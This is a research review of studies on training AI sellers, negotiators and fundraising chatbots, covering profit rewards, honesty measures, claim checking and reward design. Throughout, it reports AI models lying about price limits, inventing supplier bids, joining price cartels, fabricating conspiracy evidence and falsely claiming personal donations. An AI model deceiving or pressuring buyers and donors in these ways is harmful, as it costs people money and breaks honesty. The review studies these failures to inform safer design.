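*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on profit. The seller offers three similar products to three simulated buyers in separate chats. Each buyer takes at most one product and has a secret maximum price for each. The seller can send seven messages in total, with at most three to any one buyer.

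The buyers are copies of a model already trained to bargain over single products. Liu and colleagues kept the buyers' weights fixed while training the seller.

The reward is the seller's total profit, divided by the profit it would make by selling every product at its list price. If it breaks a rule, for example by offering a product below cost, the reward is −1. In one example, three video recorders cost the seller $55.99, $100.00 and $42.07 and have list prices of $169.99, $249.99 and $55.99. Selling all three at list price would earn $277.91. The seller gets $140 for the first recorder, which adds

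(140 − 55.99) / 277.91 ≈ 0.30

to its reward.

In conversations without rule violations, training raised the seller's share of the possible profit from 18% to 43%, while the share of products sold fell from 66% to 65%. GPT-5.4 sold 78% of the products but made 32% of the possible profit. Profit training therefore taught the seller to refuse poor offers, which a reward for purchases would have discouraged.

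Some of the gain also came from better matching of products to buyers. The trained seller sold products to the buyer who valued them most in 69% of cases, up from 54%. It can find that buyer by quoting prices and asking questions, without deceiving anyone.

None of the study's six measures covers honesty, so the effect of training on honesty is unknown. The rules forbid selling below cost but not lying about the cost. In the recorder example, the seller truthfully tells a buyer that it can't accept $40 for the third recorder because that is below cost. It would have earned the same reward for saying this about a recorder that cost $20. Honesty about costs would be unusually easy to check because the simulation stores the cost of every product.

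The reward contains one protection for buyers. Any amount above the list price doesn't count, so the seller has no incentive to charge more, even to a buyer who would pay it.

### Honesty while haggling

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots*, measured honesty. Their simulated buyers and sellers haggle over groceries. In one example, the seller could sell a bag of rice elsewhere for $1 and the buyer could buy one elsewhere for $2, so any price in between benefits both. In each round, both sides name a price and send a message. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint.

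The reward is the trained side's share of the gain from trading. For the seller, it is

(price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

At $1.70, the seller of the rice would earn 0.7. Without a deal it would earn nothing.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a seller, once with GRPO and once with a related algorithm called CISPO. They gave the seller both limits, but gave the untrained buyer only its own limit and a range for the seller's limit. GPT-5.2, which was also given both limits, rated the seller's honesty from 0 to 4. A seller that lies about its limit scores 0, one that keeps quiet without misleading scores 2, and one that helps the buyer at its own expense scores 4.

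| Change after training | Seller trained with GRPO | Seller trained with CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price, in the rice example | +$0.35 | +$0.47 |
| Deals closed | −13 pp | −28 pp |
| Seller's share of the gain | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| Honesty (0 to 4) | −0.44 | −0.72 |

Training models as buyers also made them about 0.35 points less honest with either algorithm. The reward had no term for deception, and training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

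Lying about one's price limit is less serious than inventing a product's material, because people who haggle generally expect some bluffing. Commercial models bluffed without any such training. Five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested scored between 1.04 and 1.25 when they played a seller that knew both limits. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 told a customer that it couldn't sell a loaf of bread for less than $2.30, though its limit was $1.32.

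The bluffing didn't seem to help the sellers. Economic theory predicts that the side with more information should do better, but these sellers got only 28% to 42% of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the sellers gave way to low opening offers from buyers who didn't know how low the seller could go.

Training may therefore have raised profits by making sellers hold out for higher prices, not by making them lie better. The paper compares an untrained model with one trained to play both roles, in a negotiation over salt worth at most $6.17 to the buyer. Both sellers opened with almost the same pleasantries about a fair price, but the untrained seller asked for $5.50, while the trained one asked for $7.00 and eventually got $6.50. GPT-5.2 rated the untrained seller's honesty 2 and the trained seller's 0, although the opening messages printed in the paper make no claim about the seller's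 limit. The lower rating may depend on a later message, or GPT-5.2 may have treated a high asking price as a lie. If it often did so, the fall in honesty ratings partly reflects higher asking prices.

The results for the two trained sellers fit this explanation. The seller trained with CISPO became less honest than the one trained with GRPO, and it gained less because it lost more deals.

How a reward is processed can also affect honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ranked the 16 attempts at each negotiation and trained on the ranks instead of the profits, so an attempt that earned one cent more than the next was reinforced as if the difference were much larger. When they trained a buyer with CISPO, its honesty fell by 0.18 points using the actual profits and 0.36 using the ranks. With GRPO the difference was small (0.30 and 0.35).

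### Buyers who pay too much

In the rice example, the CISPO seller's average price would be about $2.03, more than the buyer would pay elsewhere. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call this direct financial harm to the buyer. It also shows how weak the buyer was. The price is the midpoint between the two offers and can't exceed the buyer's bid, so a buyer that paid more than $2 must have bid more than $2, even though its instructions stated its limit. A person might be pressured into overpaying, but few people would do it on average.

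A seller trained against such a buyer learns to exploit mistakes that people may not make. But El and Zou point out that people may increasingly send AI assistants to shop for them. The seller would then be talking to a language model in real sales too, and exploiting the same mistakes could cost the assistant's user money.

| Study | What training rewarded | Listener during training | Measure of honesty |
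|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Winning against another pitch | 20 simulated customers | Share of pitches with misrepresentation |
| Liu and colleagues | Profit across three products | Three simulated buyers | None |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Own share of the gain from trading | One simulated buyer or seller | Rating from 0 to 4 |

### Shopping assistants and pressure

The best controlled evidence on AI shopping assistants comes from a system that researchers prompted to sell rather than trained on purchases. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted it covertly. The share fell only to 55.5% when the researchers labeled the sponsored books and warned people that the chatbot would promote some products.

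Salvi and colleagues then offered participants $1 in place of the book they had chosen. After revealing which books were sponsored, they let participants change their choice between the book and the money. A sales reward could similarly count only purchases that customers still want after learning who was paying for the advice.

None of the three training studies counted familiar sales pressure tactics such as false scarcity, repeated requests and obstacles to refusing, and their simulations give agents little opportunity to use the last two. El and Zou's simulated customers cannot refuse to buy. Liu and colleagues' simulated buyers can leave with a single command, and the seller can send each of them only three messages. A chatbot in a real shop may be able to keep asking for weeks, or may control the page where customers cancel their orders.

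An auditor could find much of this in transcripts by counting how often the chatbot asks again after a refusal and how many steps a customer needs to cancel. False scarcity is harder to establish because "only two left" is sometimes true. The auditor would also need the shop's stock records.

### A claimed 43.2% increase in sales

*SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor, 2025) claims a large gain with real customers from a system that advises human salespeople during a conversation. The system was trained with reinforcement learning on 1.2 million synthetic conversations generated with GPT-4o, but it was rewarded for accurately predicting whether the customer would buy.

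Nandakishor, who works at Deepmost Innovations, reports a 90-day test with 217 salespeople and 12,433 conversations. Salespeople randomly assigned to use the system alongside their usual tools had a 43.2% higher conversion rate (the share of conversations that ended in a sale) than those with only their usual tools. This is the author's own claim, and the paper gives neither the two conversion rates nor a margin of error. The increase could be from 10% to about 14%, or from 40% to about 57%.

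Even if the figure is correct, the system may not have persuaded more people to buy. Salespeople said it helped them identify promising customers early and divide their time better. If they stopped pursuing unlikely buyers, the conversion rate could rise without any additional sales. The paper also acknowledges that the system mainly finds correlations, so it could recommend habits that accompany success without causing it.

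Nandakishor didn't measure honesty. He reports a 9% increase in customer satisfaction, but that doesn't rule out manipulation, because people in Sabour and colleagues' trial found manipulative systems helpful too. A developer could easily use a model that predicts purchases as the reward model for an automated seller.

### The vending-machine simulation

Several tests have examined how general-purpose models run a business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine for a year, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and managing stock. Models start with $500, and their score is the money they have at the end.

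In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive simulation while inventing supplier bids. Using an invented bid on a supplier serves the same purpose as stating a false limit in haggling.

But TechRepublic seems to have combined two tests. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 earned the $11,182 running its business alone. In a separate test, three models competed at the same location and could email, trade with and pay one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The record balance therefore should not be attributed to misconduct in the competition.

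Days before the coverage, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because a model that rarely deceives people on average may do so more often when told to make as much money as possible.

Earlier results don't show a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three previous Anthropic models had deceived others for profit. The company found no such deception by Opus 4.8, which also earned less. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels (agreements between rivals to keep prices high), though less than its predecessors did. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back toward the earlier behavior.

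The results for Opus 4.8 suggest that honesty may cost money in this simulation, but that model differed from the others in many ways besides honesty. A better test would be to give the same model two sets of instructions, only one of which forbids deception, and compare the balances.

A price cartel also harms customers without anyone lying to them, so someone who read only the vending machine's conversations with customers would find nothing wrong.

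In these tests, finished models were instructed to maximize their balance. Andon Labs did not train them on vending profits. It suspects that models misbehave when their training environments reward it, but the simulation can't show what Anthropic rewarded during training.

Andon Labs also operates real vending machines, which it monitors for problems such as scamming customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Real customers can complain, demand refunds or stop buying, so profit may reward honesty more on these machines than in a simulation.

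### What deployed systems are trained on

None of the deployed systems described here is known to have learned from real customers' purchases. SalesRLAgent comes closest, but it learned to predict sales in synthetic conversations. Anthropic has run a real shop with a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, and in the second phase it tried to improve Claudius's performance with better tools, including a customer database and an improved inventory system. The vending machines use existing language models.

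Many people reasonably presume that commercial sales chatbots are trained on whether customers buy, since companies have the sales records and an obvious motive. Training also needs little computing, as each of El and Zou's runs took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. They also trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI rejected their election data as unsafe but accepted the sales data, and the resulting model gained up to 8 points in simulated sales. These results show that a company could train a chatbot on purchases, but they don't show how many companies do.

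A company can also optimize a chatbot for sales without changing the model's weights. It might write ten sets of instructions, try each on a few thousand customers and keep the one that sells most. If one set leads the chatbot to falsely claim that products are running out, and those claims increase sales, the company could select it without anyone noticing why it sold more. For an auditor, how the company chose the instructions and whether anyone checked the chatbot's claims under them are therefore as important as whether the chatbot was trained on purchases.

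## Grounding and checking factual claims

People are poor at telling when a chatbot is misleading them, even after several conversations with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been either right or wrong every time so far. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the bad record persuaded them 21% of the time and the one with the good record 67%. Without that feedback, the chatbot with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the good record 38%.

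Donors and customers seldom get such feedback, so someone has to check the claims before they see them.

### Answers borrowed from earlier conversations

One early approach took factual answers from text that people had already written. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, built a fundraising chatbot called RAP. When a user asks a factual question, RAP finds the most similar question in PersuasionForGood and returns the answer a human persuader gave. It sends chattier messages to BlenderBot 2.0, a general chatbot that can search the web. Another model then adds the next tactic on a fixed list, such as an emotional appeal.

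This process doesn't check whether the human persuader's claims were right, so if a persuader guessed how much of each donated dollar reaches children, RAP will repeat the guess.

Chen and colleagues tested RAP on 108 students, some of whom talked with a version that had only the list of tactics. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated RAP more competent than that version (3.00 against 2.53) but hardly more persuasive (2.72 against 2.63, a difference that could be due to chance). The study didn't measure how accurate RAP's claims were.

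The list of tactics included a false statement. In one conversation, RAP generated the line "I am going to donate a bit of my money to Save the Children," and the user replied that this encouraged them to get into the habit of donating too.

### Checking a draft before sending it

Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, added a check. Their system, PersuaBot, works in five steps:

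1. A language model drafts a persuasive reply.
2. The model splits the draft into parts according to the tactic each part uses, such as telling a story about a child.
3. It breaks each part into factual claims, searches a collection of documents for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports each claim.
4. If a claim has no support, the model searches for other facts that would serve the same tactic. If it finds none, it drops the tactic and reports the gap to the developer.
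5. The model rewrites the whole reply using the facts it found, including any that answer the user's question.

The fourth step is the main innovation. In one example, the model made up a story for its draft about Maria, a girl who had left school to help her family until Save the Children stepped in. PersuaBot searched for an inspiring story about a child the charity had saved, and found two sisters in Yemen whom the charity had helped after a landmine injured them. Deleting Maria would have left the reply without a story, and searching for her name would have found nothing useful.

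The check also stops made-up claims tailored to the listener. When a simulated user showed interest in military history, GPT-3.5 without the check claimed that Save the Children had recently launched a project to restore a war memorial. While raising money for Doctors Without Borders from a similar user, PersuaBot drafted a sentence about the charity's aid to military personnel but left it out after finding no support for it.

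### One claim, step by step

Suppose the woman in the school-meals example asks where her money goes, and the system drafts this reply: "I'm glad you asked. $2 feeds five children for a month. I donated this morning myself, and time is running out."

The extraction step takes one claim to check from the second sentence, that $2 feeds five children for a month, and none from the first. The second sentence's tactic is to explain what a small gift achieves.

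*Retrieval.* The system searches the charity's fact sheet and finds that a dollar buys four school meals.

*Verdict.* The claim is false, because five children who each eat lunch on 20 school days need 100 meals and $2 buys only eight. A checker has to do this arithmetic to find the error. One that only looks for similar wording might accept it, since the claim and the fact sheet both say that a small sum feeds children. If the fact sheet said only that small gifts help, the right verdict would be "not enough information". PersuaBot replaces claims that lack support, so it would replace this one in either case.

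PersuaBot searches for what a small gift pays for and rewrites its reply to say, "Your $2 would pay for eight school meals." This step can introduce a new error. For example, "Your $2 would feed eight children" is true for a single lunch, but a potential donor could easily take it to mean much more. PersuaBot doesn't check the reply again after rewriting it.

### What checking did to persuasion

Furumai and colleagues had 160 people each role-play a conversation about donating with one of four systems, 40 people per system. Raters then checked 465 claims from the conversations against the charity's website.

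| System | Claims with support | Persuasiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 94.3% | 3.9 |
| An earlier chatbot designed for factual answers | 88.8% | 3.1 |
| RAP, rebuilt with GPT-3.5 | 79.9% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 76.1% | 3.5 |

PersuaBot's lead of 0.4 points over GPT-3.5 is about the same size as its margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that checking didn't make the system noticeably less persuasive. The factual chatbot did worse, perhaps because it removed unsupported claims without finding replacements. These ratings come from a role-play in which nobody could give money, so they are weak evidence about donations.

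In simulated conversations about donating, 79% of GPT-3.5's claims were supported when users were receptive, compared with 64% when they were resistant. PersuaBot's share fell from 100% to 91%. The Old Bailey prosecutors also invented more when the juror was stubborn. This pattern did not always hold, since with Llama 3 as the underlying model, claims were better supported when users were resistant.

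The label "supported" also means only that a claim matches the charity's own website. PersuaBot reassured one skeptical user by saying that 85% of the charity's spending went to program services. The check would pass that figure even if it were misleading. A developer could add independent sources, such as charity evaluators, with little extra work.

### Later systems

Retrieval has since become common in persuasive systems, but it is not always used to check facts. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that searches a network of linked arguments for those that fit the conversation and a political position. The arguments it selects are relevant but not necessarily accurate.

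*DialogXpert* (2025) gives its fundraising model instructions such as "share a short, emotional personal story about a child helped by the charity." The instruction doesn't supply a story, which encourages the model to invent one, as in the Maria example.

A simpler approach is to list a few facts in the prompt and forbid the model from stating any others. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), the persuader receives a description of Save the Children and an explanation of how donations reach it. It is instructed never to invent "facts, numbers, ratings, or sources", and to return to the facts it has or to the listener's concerns if it lacks a detail. This takes less computation than a five-step check, but it works only if the model follows the instructions.

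### Telling a persuader to be accurate

The best evidence on such instructions comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

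In one experiment with 814 people, researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. In another with 818 people, they withdrew that permission and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments".

| | Allowed to invent evidence | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, arguing for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief, arguing against it | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| False claims, arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
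| False claims, arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The model lost about 62% of its effect when it argued for a conspiracy theory and about 15% when it argued against one, though the smaller loss could be due to chance.

The model mostly followed the instruction. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, so when arguing for a theory, the model made fewer than one false claim per conversation, down from roughly three. It also failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of those conversations. Often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

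Costello and colleagues attribute the lost effect largely to these refusals. A rough calculation gives them a little less than half of it. If belief fell by 14.4 points in 14.8% of conversations and rose by 4.55 on average across all of them, the average rise in the rest was

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

About four of the 7.3 points the model lost therefore came from having to argue with better facts, and about three came from changing sides.

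The comparison is imperfect because the two groups came from separate experiments, and the second group was about 11 years younger on average. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the second experiment and call its results exploratory. The comparison is also between a model that may lie and one that must not, so a persuader with neither instruction would probably have lost less. Still, a difference in age would not easily explain a loss this large on one side and hardly any on the other.

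This suggests that a fundraiser who makes only accurate claims should lose few donations if the charity uses its money well, for example by really providing four meals for a dollar, but could lose many if the charity has achieved little with its donors' money.

Costello and colleagues also gave four newer models permission to invent evidence for the theories. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The other three mostly complied:

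| Model | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |

Of these three models, the one that lied least was the most persuasive. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that lying makes a model less persuasive, but it is another sign that a persuader doesn't need most of its lies.

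Instructions to be accurate have failed elsewhere. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) told language models to make companies' climate reports look greener without making them less accurate, but several of the rewritten reports contained many invented claims, especially figures for emissions cuts. The Old Bailey prosecutors also fabricated despite an instruction to be honest, and they did so more after training. Costello and colleagues' model had no such training. An instruction that works on an ordinary model may therefore stop working once a developer trains that model on donations, unless the training also penalizes false claims.

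### True facts that mislead

Even with the accuracy instruction, people's belief in the conspiracy theories rose by 4.6 points. It rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of those conversations whose claims were most accurate. The model seems to have used mostly true facts to support mostly false conclusions, for example by leaving out context. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*. A system that checks claims one at a time can't catch it, because each claim passes.

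In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured how a goal changes the way models present true information. They gave 12 model configurations three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each configuration wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up.

The goal hardly affected which facts appeared. Even in the most biased model, the balance shifted by only about one fact in every 11 summaries. Wording changed much more. The researchers scored each mention of a fact as 1 if the wording favored the institution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against it. The goal raised the average score by 0.15 to 0.30. A rise of 0.2 is equivalent to one mention in five changing from neutral to favorable, as when "$8,900" becomes "just $8,900". Most models also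 moved favorable facts closer to the beginning of the summary.

Omission could easily be more common in conversation than in summaries. Six facts fit into a summary, but a fundraiser who writes two sentences at a time has to leave most of them out. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a worker for a simulated charity that hadn't yet helped 100 children talks at length about a planned community kitchen in Kenya and never mentions the charity's record. A count of deceptive claims misses this omission, though a donor would probably want to know the record.

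A checker could judge the overall impression as well as the individual claims, but current models do this unreliably. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) offers model judges a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but leave out important context, and finds that they use it too rarely. Using the method from *JANUS*, a developer could instead have the model answer the same question from the same facts without asking for a donation, then compare the two replies. If the neutral reply mentions that half of last year's budget went on advertising and the fundraising reply doesn't, the omission is easy to see. This works only if the fact sheet includes the advertising budget, and charities have little reason to include it.

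### "I donated this morning" and "time is running out"

The last sentence of the school-meals draft is harder to check than the second because no document about the charity records whether the chatbot donated this morning. A system that removes every unsupported claim would delete the statement if it classified it as a factual claim, but a system that removes only claims its sources contradict would keep it.

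A developer can ban claims of personal experience without searching for evidence, because a chatbot has no money, children or childhood. Furumai and colleagues measured this separately by asking people to rate how far each chatbot avoided pretending to be human. PersuaBot scored 3.8 out of 5 and RAP 3.2. One person who had talked with RAP complained that it claimed to donate regularly.

False deadlines raise the same question about missing evidence. The fact sheet has nothing on whether a sponsor is doubling gifts for ten minutes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a strict rule to agents that deal with customers. The auditor lists every factual claim and counts a fee, deadline or required step as false if the company's policy doesn't support it. The same rule would count the sponsor claim as false. It would also reject a real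 matching offer that began yesterday if nobody had updated the fact sheet, but a charity can fix that by adding one line.

The strict rule doesn't help with paltering, because under the auditor's instructions a true statement never counts as a false claim. It also rarely applies to vague urgency. PersuaBot opened one conversation by telling a potential donor to Doctors Without Borders that "Time is of the essence". That is arguably true of any medical charity, and "please decide now" makes no factual claim.

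## Politeness and empathy terms in the reward

Some researchers have tried to change the persuader's manner, rather than check its claims, by adding terms for politeness and empathy to its reward. They did this mainly to make it more persuasive. In *PEPDS*, Mishra, Samad and colleagues (2022) argue that even a good argument can fail if it sounds cold or forceful, and that polite wording can emphasize the listener's freedom to refuse.

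PEPDS stands for "polite, empathetic persuasive dialogue system". It raises money for Save the Children, and its reward combines five goals.

### Five terms in one score

Mishra and colleagues started from the same model as Shi and colleagues and trained it in much the same way on recorded human conversations, but with two candidate replies at each turn instead of ten. Each candidate's score was a weighted sum:

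R = 0.3 × persuasion + 0.3 × emotion + 0.2 × politeness + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × non-repetition.

| Term | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Using the same tactic as the human persuader did at that point |
| Emotion | Expressing the same one of 23 emotions |
| Politeness | Using the same one of three kinds of politeness |
| Coherence | Wording close to the human's reply |
| Non-repetition | Sharing few words with the system's previous reply |

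The persuasion term gives the system a higher score for announcing a gift of its own if the human persuader announced one. The term does not depend on whether the listener donates.

The politeness term doesn't favor polite replies over rude ones either. Three annotators sorted about 5,300 of the human persuaders' replies into categories from linguistics, none of which is for rudeness. *Positive politeness* is friendly and makes the listener feel good about herself, so it can easily include flattery. *Negative politeness* avoids imposing on her, and *off-record* politeness hints at something and leaves her to work it out.

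Classifiers supply the first three scores. Suppose a classifier gives a probability P that the candidate has the same label as the human's reply. The score is then

P − 2 × (1 − P) = 3P − 2,

so a reply with a 90% chance of matching earns 0.7, and one with a 50% chance loses 0.5. (This version of the formula comes from Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic Persuasion*, an earlier paper by the same group. The one printed in the PEPDS paper would give every candidate the same score. Both papers also print the repetition term so that it rewards repetition, which is presumably another slip.) The politeness classifier was right about 90% of the time, the tactic classifier 73% and the emotion classifier 67%.

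The human's own reply earned a fixed reward of 10, whereas no candidate reply could earn more than 1. As a result, much of the training probably taught the model to copy people, whatever the five weights were.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can move the policy. With the setting Mishra and colleagues used, if a good reply has a probability of 10% before an update, raising it above 12% during that update doesn't further improve the training objective.

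They chose the weights by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is better. Scores for the combinations they tried ranged only from 11.07 to 11.31, and one they rejected did very slightly better than the one they chose. The weights therefore don't reflect any judgment about how much politeness is worth compared with persuasion.

Empathy also comes from a separate step after training. A classifier checks each reply, and a second model rewrites those labeled unempathetic. For example, the second model added "That is understandable" before a question about past donations.

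### What the raters measured

According to the classifiers, 60% of the trained system's replies used a persuasive tactic, compared with 49% for the starting model. The trained system's kind of politeness matched the human's in 41% of replies, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three kinds. The paper gives no matching figure for the starting model, so it is unclear whether the politeness term had any effect.

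The rewriting step raised the share of empathetic replies from 67% to 78%, close to the level of the human persuaders the system had learned from. Annotators had classed about 80% of the persuaders' replies as empathetic.

Three employees of the research group then rated 40 conversations.

| System | Persuasiveness (1 to 5) | Empathy (1 to 5) | Donation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | Not rated | 50% |
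| Shi and colleagues | 2.98 | Not rated | 61% |
| Samad and colleagues | 3.91 | 3.51 | 68% |
| PEPDS without rewriting | 3.39 | 3.91 | 64% |
| PEPDS | 3.77 | 4.21 | 67% |

The first two rows are identical to figures that Shi and colleagues had already published, which came from about 50 paid strangers per system who typed their donations privately. The PEPDS figure is the share of conversations in which the researchers' colleagues judged that the user had agreed to donate. Even if the two measures were comparable, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Dalmiere and colleagues nevertheless repeated the 67% as a donation rate in 2026.

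The comparison between the last two rows is fairer because the same people rated both versions. Rewriting raised the ratings for empathy and persuasiveness, but the increase of three percentage points in donors is only about one extra donor in 40 conversations. The politeness ratings, 3.86 and 4.03, fall outside the 1-to-3 scale that the paper describes.

Samad and colleagues trained their system with four reward terms, giving emotion a weight of 0.55 and persuasion 0.25. Twenty people talked with it, and 68% reportedly agreed to donate. Since 68% of 20 is 13.6, the percentage must be based on something other than one decision per person.

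Neither study measured manipulation, regret or the accuracy of the system's claims. Samad and colleagues warn that others could use a similar method to coerce or manipulate people, and that persuasion can lead them to conclusions they wouldn't have reached using their full judgment. The paper's response is to appeal to an ethical intention and a good cause, but neither protects people from a system that has learned to make things up.

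The published conversations show why someone should have checked. In one, the PEPDS chatbot claimed to have worked with Save the Children for two years and said the charity's headquarters was in Nairobi, when it is in London. When the user wasn't sure about donating, the chatbot asked, "Do you really care about children?" The user said yes and later gave 50 cents. The conversation received 5 out of 5 for persuasiveness, 4 out of 5 for empathy and full marks for politeness.

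Samad and colleagues' system told one user that it planned to donate two dollars, and the user gave 10 cents. It more honestly told another user that it couldn't confirm whether the charity was trustworthy, and that user gave 30 cents. Two conversations are too few to show which approach works better, but the same reward allowed both.

Later systems have kept the basic design. *GENTEEL-NEGOTIATOR* (Priya, Chigrupaatii and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for negotiation strategy, politeness, coherence and engagingness, with no term for honesty. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) combines a reward model trained on human preferences, a language model that judges persuasive behavior and compliance with company procedure, and programmed checks of numbers, formatting and other rules. A charming tone can't change the result of a programmed check, but if the check is one term in a sum, a high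 enough score on the other terms can make up for failing it.

### How a kind tone can pay for a lie

Suppose the developer of the school-meals system adds an honesty term to a reward like this one. The system considers two replies to the woman who asked where her money goes:

- *Warm and false:* "I completely understand, and it's kind of you to ask. A sponsor is doubling every gift, but only for the next ten minutes. Would you feel comfortable giving a dollar?"
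- *Blunt and honest:* "A dollar buys four meals. The accounts come out in spring. Yes or no?"

The weights and scores below are invented.

| Term | Weight | Warm and false | Blunt and honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a donation | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Empathy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Politeness | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The first reply loses 0.20 for the lie, but its tone adds 0.26 more than the blunt reply's does. The empathy and politeness terms give the dishonest reply the higher reward, even though they sound like safeguards. Without them, the honest reply would have won by 0.40 to 0.24.

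A warm, honest reply with the same tone scores and a 50% chance of a donation would score 0.76, higher than either of them. But the model might rarely write such a reply when it generates only two candidates at each turn, as in PEPDS.

Even when the model can write equally warm replies, the sum puts a price on lying. A lie pays whenever

increase in the chance of a donation > honesty weight / donation weight.

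Here the lie would have to raise the chance by more than 0.2 / 0.4, or 50 percentage points. If the honesty weight were 0.02, any increase above 5 points would be enough. The developer has to choose the weight before knowing how well the system's lies will work.

Zeng and colleagues' reward for agreement, donations and not changing one's mind has the same weakness, because it gives more credit for agreeing than it deducts for a broken promise.

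### Setting a minimum

A weighted sum of n terms asks training to

maximize w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ.

A *constraint* takes honesty out of the sum and requires a minimum level of it. If R is the sum of the other terms, H is honesty and c is the minimum, training should

maximize the average of R, subject to the average of H ≥ c.

A high score for tone can't compensate for missing the minimum.

The strictest kind of constraint applies to every reply. Shi and colleagues' filter, for example, discards any candidate that is repetitive or inconsistent, however persuasive it is. About 84% of candidates passed. The exception was when all ten candidates failed, which happened 0.2% of the time. The system then wrote one more sentence and sent it anyway.

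A filter stops bad replies from going out but doesn't teach the model to write better ones. To train under a constraint, a developer can give honesty an adjustable weight, λ, and raise it until the minimum is met:

1. Set λ to 0 and train on R + λH for one batch of conversations.
2. Measure the average honesty in that batch.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (c − average honesty), or with 0 if the result is negative. The constant η sets how fast λ changes.
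4. Repeat with the next batch.

Suppose c is 0.98 and η is 5. If honesty averages 0.90 in the first batch, λ becomes 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. The blunt reply then scores 0.30 + 0.4 = 0.70, more than the warm lie, which still scores 0.60 because its honesty is 0. If honesty averages 0.94 in the next batch, λ rises to 0.6. If average honesty later reaches 1, λ falls by 0.1.

Once λ settles, the training score is a weighted sum again. The advantage is that the developer sets the required level of honesty and the procedure finds the weight that achieves it. The system may still lie often in early batches, while λ is low.

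Requiring an average honesty score of 0.98 would still allow the system to lie in 2% of conversations, and training could concentrate those lies on the people most likely to believe them. The minimum also has to apply to honesty rather than politeness, because a minimum politeness score of 0.5 would reject the blunt truth and let the warm lie through.

The prompt in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* instructs the persuader to get as large a donation as possible and not to invent facts. Nothing enforces the second instruction as a constraint, so if the two conflict, the model may follow either one.

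### Does empathy protect the listener?

The case for politeness as a safeguard comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They argue that a request threatens the listener's "face", which includes her wish to act freely. Negative politeness reduces this threat by making the request easier to refuse. PEPDS's rewriting model sometimes did this, as when it changed "we could donate a portion of the payment" into a sentence beginning "if you decide you would like to donate". A system that responds to feelings might also detect that someone is short of money and stop asking.

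But El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rapport serves manipulation as well as honest argument, and some designs openly use it to get a result. *DialogXpert* lists an instruction to affirm the listener's views "to build rapport and trust" alongside one to ask for a larger donation. *EvoEmo* (2025), which studies emotion in price negotiations, observes that frustration can lead people to make concessions too early. A seller that recognizes frustration could slow down or use the moment to press for a concession.

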